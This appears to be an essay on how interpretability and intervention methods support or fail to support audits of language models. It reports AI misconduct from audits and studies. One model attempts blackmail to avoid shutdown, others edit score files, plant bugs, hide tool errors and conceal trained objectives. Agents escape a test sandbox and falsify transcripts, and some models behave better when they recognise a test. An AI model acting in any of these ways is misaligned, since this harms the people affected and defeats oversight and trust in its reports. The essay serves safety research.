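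One of Bleher's test networks sorts points in a plane by quadrant. At the point (2, 2), two first-layer neurons that detect positive coordinates each have an activation of 2, and a second-layer neuron adds these activations to get 4. An ordinary ablation sets the second-layer neuron to 0 but leaves the detectors at 2, a combination that no input produces. Bleher's method instead moves the point to (0, 0), where all three activations are 0.

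This keeps the state natural, but the method's links show which neurons have to change together when the input changes, so they cannot replace a measurement of causal influence. For example, the method links the second-layer neuron to the detectors that feed it, although a later neuron cannot influence an earlier one in this network. In 26 of 32 comparisons, existing circuit-finding methods also kept every link that followed a direct connection.

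The method is also far from usable on a language model. Bleher tested it on ReLU networks with seven or eight hidden neurons. In a network of N neurons, the number of tests needed to check interactions involving groups of up to k neurons grows as N^(k+1), or about a trillion for 1,000 neurons and groups of three. The method also found structures about as large in networks with random, untrained weights as in trained ones, so a complex result doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

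### Patches that open a new path

Many experiments patch a single direction in a component's activations, on the theory that the direction represents one concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, h₁ and h₃ both equal x, while h₂ is always 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no effect on it. The table shows the result of running the network on x = 1 and patching in activations from x = 3.

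| What the experimenter patches | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both h₁ and h₂, completely | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching the combined direction of h₁ and h₂ has the same effect as patching h₃, the unit the network uses. The two inputs differ in h₁, and the patch adds half of that difference to h₂, which does not normally vary but is strongly connected to the output. Patching both units completely leaves h₂ at 0 and does not change the output.

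*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect, because that effect may come from a dormant path.

Researchers can check for this error by removing the part of the direction that has no link to the output and patching what remains. In the small network, only h₂ remains, and patching it changes nothing because its value is the same for both inputs. If the remaining part had kept most of the original effect, that would have been evidence for a real mechanism. Checking the size of the patch would not catch the error, because the patch moves the activations by 1.4, only half the distance between the two natural states.

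Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. An effect larger than the whole component's does not prove an illusion either, because a direction that the original researchers accepted as genuine also had one. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions researchers make when they use activation patching, and calls for them to state such assumptions openly.

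### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even a clean intervention may not show which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could try every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested explanations by two standard criteria. The first is that a circuit, run alone, gives the same outputs as the full network. The second is that a proposed algorithm and the network still give the same outputs after the experimenter changes an intermediate value in the algorithm and makes the matching change in the network.

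Many different circuits in the XOR network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Two candidate algorithms passed the second test with perfect scores, and each matched the network in more than one place. An analyst who tried only one algorithm and got a perfect score would have had no reason to look for another.

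Some of these explanations may be compatible. If a network has two routes that can each produce the behaviour, both circuits are real and both will pass the first test, but it would be a mistake to assume that disabling one stops the behaviour. Rival algorithms are more troublesome, because they give different accounts of the same computation. As a practical response, Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. Their study used tiny networks and simple tasks, so it doesn't show how many rival explanations a language model would have. But larger networks offer more places to find a match, too many for anyone to check them all.

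Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, as Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the full wiring of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as its "behaviours". They then removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games.

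Jonas and Kording found that disabling certain transistors in a chip stopped Donkey Kong but not the other games they tested. Each transistor does a small part of a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use. Calling one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic of lesion studies might suggest, would therefore be misleading. The measurement was correct, but it did not explain how the chip runs the game, and it would be a poor guide to how disabling the same transistor affects another game. Like researchers studying a language model, Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and could intervene exactly on every part. They lacked the right units, such as adders and registers, and a set of behaviours varied enough to reveal what those units do.

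### What this means for the readings

These faults are reasons to design interventions better, but they don't make attention patterns, weights or Jacobians more trustworthy. Further interventions exposed most of the faults. Gong and colleagues found the backups by removing heads together, and confirmed the backups' role by freezing them. Patching a whole MLP layer exposed the illusory direction inside it.

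A misleading intervention can also lead researchers to misjudge a reading. Grant and colleagues note that researchers often use an intervention as the final test of whether a feature found by correlation is meaningful. A reading that ranks GPT-2 Small's three main name heads at the top would look wrong next to a drop in the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, although it would be right about what those heads do in the intact model. A patch can also seem to confirm a reading by activating a dormant path. For example, Gurnee and colleagues got more of the expected answers from the Jacobian lens when they doubled the strength of their swaps, but a stronger swap is also more likely to push activations outside their natural range.

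The right intervention depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would still produce a harmful answer without a particular head should let the rest of the model respond, because self-repair is part of what would happen. To measure what the head contributes in normal use, the auditor should hold later components at their original values so that compensation cannot hide the contribution. A reading that describes the head's contribution in normal use would not match the result of the first intervention, even if both measurements were perfect.

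## What audits of AI models have rested on

An audit of a language model often starts with a suspicion, such as that the model detects when someone is testing it and behaves better as a result. The auditor may then claim that the model represents the idea "this is a test", or that this representation changes what the model does. An auditor who finds nothing may claim that the model has no such mechanism. These claims need different evidence, and so does the claim that the findings hold for texts the auditor never tried, which matters to anyone who relies on the audit.

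| Claim | Attention pattern | Weights | Jacobian | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The representation is present | Shows where a head could have read it, but not what it read | Show that the model could use it, but not that it is active | An average Jacobian can name it if a single word fits | Supports the claim if changing it changes what the model reports |
| It drives the behaviour | Suggests heads to test | Suggest routes to test | Estimates the effect of a small change | Measures the effect on the texts tested |
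| No such mechanism exists | Can rule out one position's contribution to one head | Can rule out one direct link | Misses routes that are inactive on this text | Misses backups unless the auditor removes them too |
| The finding holds on new inputs | Changes with every text | Stay the same, but their effects vary | Changes with every text, and an average may fit none of them | Requires new experiments |

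Evidence for the first claim does not automatically support the second. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. They then made it begin a new answer by choosing the option it had rejected. Right after the forced choice, the word "BUT" was prominent in the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make a model produce. The model still argued for the forced option in 88% of cases and never argued for the one it had preferred, although an auditor who saw the "BUT" might have expected it to object.

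Weights are useful for deciding what to test. Gurnee and colleagues used them to find the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copy lens directions most strongly and accurately from one position to another. Ablating these heads showed that they mattered for a task in which the researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model named the word in 54% of trials normally and in 9% with the selected heads ablated. Ablating the same number of random heads did not reduce its success.

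### Words read from inside Claude

Anthropic's researchers used the Jacobian lens on six scenarios from their audits of Claude models and published the results in July 2026. The lens showed words that suggested what the model had recognised or was planning, often before anything similar appeared in its output. The researchers intervened on these words in only one scenario.

| Model and scenario | Words in the lens | Intervention on these words |
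|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down | "fake", "fictional" | ablation |
| Same scenario | "leverage", "threat", "survival" | none |
| Opus 4.5 receives fabricated search results | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | none |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug and plants one | "panic", "fake" | none |
| Opus 4.6 edits a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | none |
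| Opus 4.6 replaces a tool's wrong result without saying so | "hiding", "secret" | none |
| Opus 4.6 treats a subagent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | none |

In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down that day and is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as staged. To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments at every position. They ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the prompt, with and without the ablation.

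| Result | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

By ablating the directions rather than only reading them, the researchers could make the causal claim that recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well. It was not the only reason, because the model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of the ablated runs, usually on ethical grounds. The main weakness is that the researchers compared the ablated model with an undisturbed one. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model in general. But a general disturbance would not easily explain why the model kept reasoning coherently but stopped calling the scenario a test.

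The evidence about "leverage" is weaker. The word appeared as the model read about the affair, which suggests that the model had detected an opportunity for blackmail. But the word did not predict an attempt, since the undisturbed model never made one. The researchers did not remove "leverage" in the runs that led to blackmail, so its role in those 13 attempts is unknown.

Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, is another way to intervene on a model's awareness of being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's earlier work on a Claude Sonnet model as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

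The other five scenarios rest on reading alone. In the four with Opus 4.6, the transcripts already showed what the model had done, so the lens mainly provided evidence of intent. When the model typed false values into the score file, "manipulation" appeared in the lens, and "realistic" appeared over the sentence where it decided to make the edit. The research paper says that "realistic" likely indicates an intent to make the data look plausible. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says more firmly that the lens reveals the model's intentions. But "manipulation" could also describe an ordinary operation on data.

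The case of the fabricated search results would be easier to test. The results included a claim that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 left them out of its answer and invented some research progress instead. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left them out because it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. If so, removing the directions for "fake" and "injection" should make the model more likely to mention the results.

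### An ablation with a better control

A training experiment in the same paper has a control that the blackmail experiment lacks. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted its task to ask, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had planted a software bug and then claimed to have discovered it. In the other, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees.

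The training made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the lens. The researchers removed the directions for these words from both the trained model and the original. The table shows average dishonesty on a scale from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (active deception).

| Test | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
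| Role with a deceptive aim | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation had no effect on the original model but undid most of the improvement in the trained one. The disturbance alone therefore can't explain the result, and the improvement must have depended largely on the removed directions. On the second test, the ablation also made the original model more dishonest. The gap between the two ablated models was still 0.25, compared with 0.33 before the ablation, so most of the benefit of training survived and must have come from changes that the researchers did not remove.

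### Planted objectives

Nobody knows what an audit of an ordinary model should find, so it is hard to tell how much the audit missed. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a hidden objective and testing whether auditors can discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

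Four teams investigated this model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features much as transcoders do. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, without access to its weights or training data. This suggests that the extra access helped, but it does not show which part was essential, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data.

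Later work suggests that auditors do not always need the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

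The tool's training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but those descriptions can be false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to audit Opus 4.6, it indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. They checked such findings with other methods, including different interpretability tools and changes to the prompt.

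Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the model from the blind exercise. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even for questions as unrelated to the objective as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The older logit lens showed neither word, even for the model with the objective.

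The researchers had an easier task than the four teams because they knew the objective and which words to count. Most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "AI", "chat" and "assistant", so a team without this knowledge might have overlooked the two that mattered. The researchers also only read the representation and did not intervene on it. Removing the "reward" direction and checking whether the model still added chocolate to its recipes would test whether the representation drove the behaviour.

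A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making code appear to pass its tests. The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding requests to versions of the model from four stages of its training and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens.

| Stage | Deception-related words in the lens at the start of an answer |
|---|---|
| Comparison model | almost none |
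| After reading synthetic documents about cheating | many |
| After reinforcement learning, when it had learned to cheat | more |
| After safety training, which only partly corrected it | fewer, but still present |

The words were already common in the second stage, before the reinforcement learning that taught the model to cheat, so the lens may have picked up what the documents were about as well as any disposition to deceive. An auditor who saw these words in an unfamiliar model would have good reason to investigate, but could not conclude from them that the model cheats. The researchers describe the lens as a screening tool. They again did not ablate the words.

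The choice of prompts also mattered. On requests that had nothing to do with code, the lens showed no sign of deception at any stage. The model misbehaved mostly when coding, so the lens was probably right about those requests. But an auditor who had tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

### Audits that rely on what a model writes

Many investigations use no readings of a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The outside investigators, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, could not run the main model involved. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, according to Henry (2026) in *Unread, Not Unreadable*.

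The agents had an incentive to alter this evidence because they believed a scorer would read it. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. The transcripts could show what the agents did and how they explained it, but not whether the explanations matched the computation behind their actions.

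Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the year to December 2026 towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

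Tools that translate a model's activity into text have progressed further, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, similarly says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

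Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a few token positions with very noisy gradients can distort the average that the Jacobian lens depends on. Their corrected version shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so the original lens sometimes missed steps the model was using.

### Why absence is the hardest claim

An auditor's tests tend to expose components wrongly ranked as important, but not important ones ranked too low. Suppose 10 of a model's 10,000 components matter for some behaviour. An auditor ranks all 10,000 by gradient, ablates the top 100, and confirms that 8 of them matter. Every result is correct, but the auditor can't tell from them that two other components matter. If the auditor also ablated 300 of the remaining 9,900 at random, the chance of including at least one of the two would be only about 6%.

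Even then, the ablation might show nothing, because a gated component or a dormant backup may have no effect on the texts tested. A reading that misses such a component looks the same as it would if the component did not matter. The logit lens missed the hidden objective in this way, showing neither "reward" nor "bias" in a model trained to satisfy a reward model's biases.

The blackmail experiment shows how this can happen when an audit relies on behaviour. The model made no blackmail attempts in 180 undisturbed runs. If those runs were independent, this would imply with 95% confidence that the true rate on those prompts was below about 1.7%. The rate rose to 7% when the researchers removed the signs that the model had recognised a test. Both figures can be correct because they describe different states of the model. The lower figure could be too reassuring, since a model in real use may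 see no sign of a test. The higher one may not apply either, because the ablation could have put the model in a state it would never enter by itself.

The Jacobian lens cannot fill this gap by itself. It has trouble with ideas that have no one-word name, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model may carry out a well-practised behaviour without representing it in a form the lens can read. Enough training could make a harmful behaviour unreadable to the lens in this way.

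Companies still have to claim that certain problems are absent when they decide whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that the company does not know about. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the models' actual training, and the results of the company's alignment assessment.

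Several lines of evidence are stronger than one only if they do not share a weakness. Three independent methods that each miss 20% of dangerous models would all miss a given dangerous model 0.8% of the time. If all three fail on the same models, for example because those models recognise tests, the figure stays at 20%. Anthropic lists two related limitations: models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes, and some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

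Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

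The review was relatively brief, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models themselves. They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. An auditor can make that argument without showing that a harmful mechanism is absent, but the argument weakens as models become more capable.
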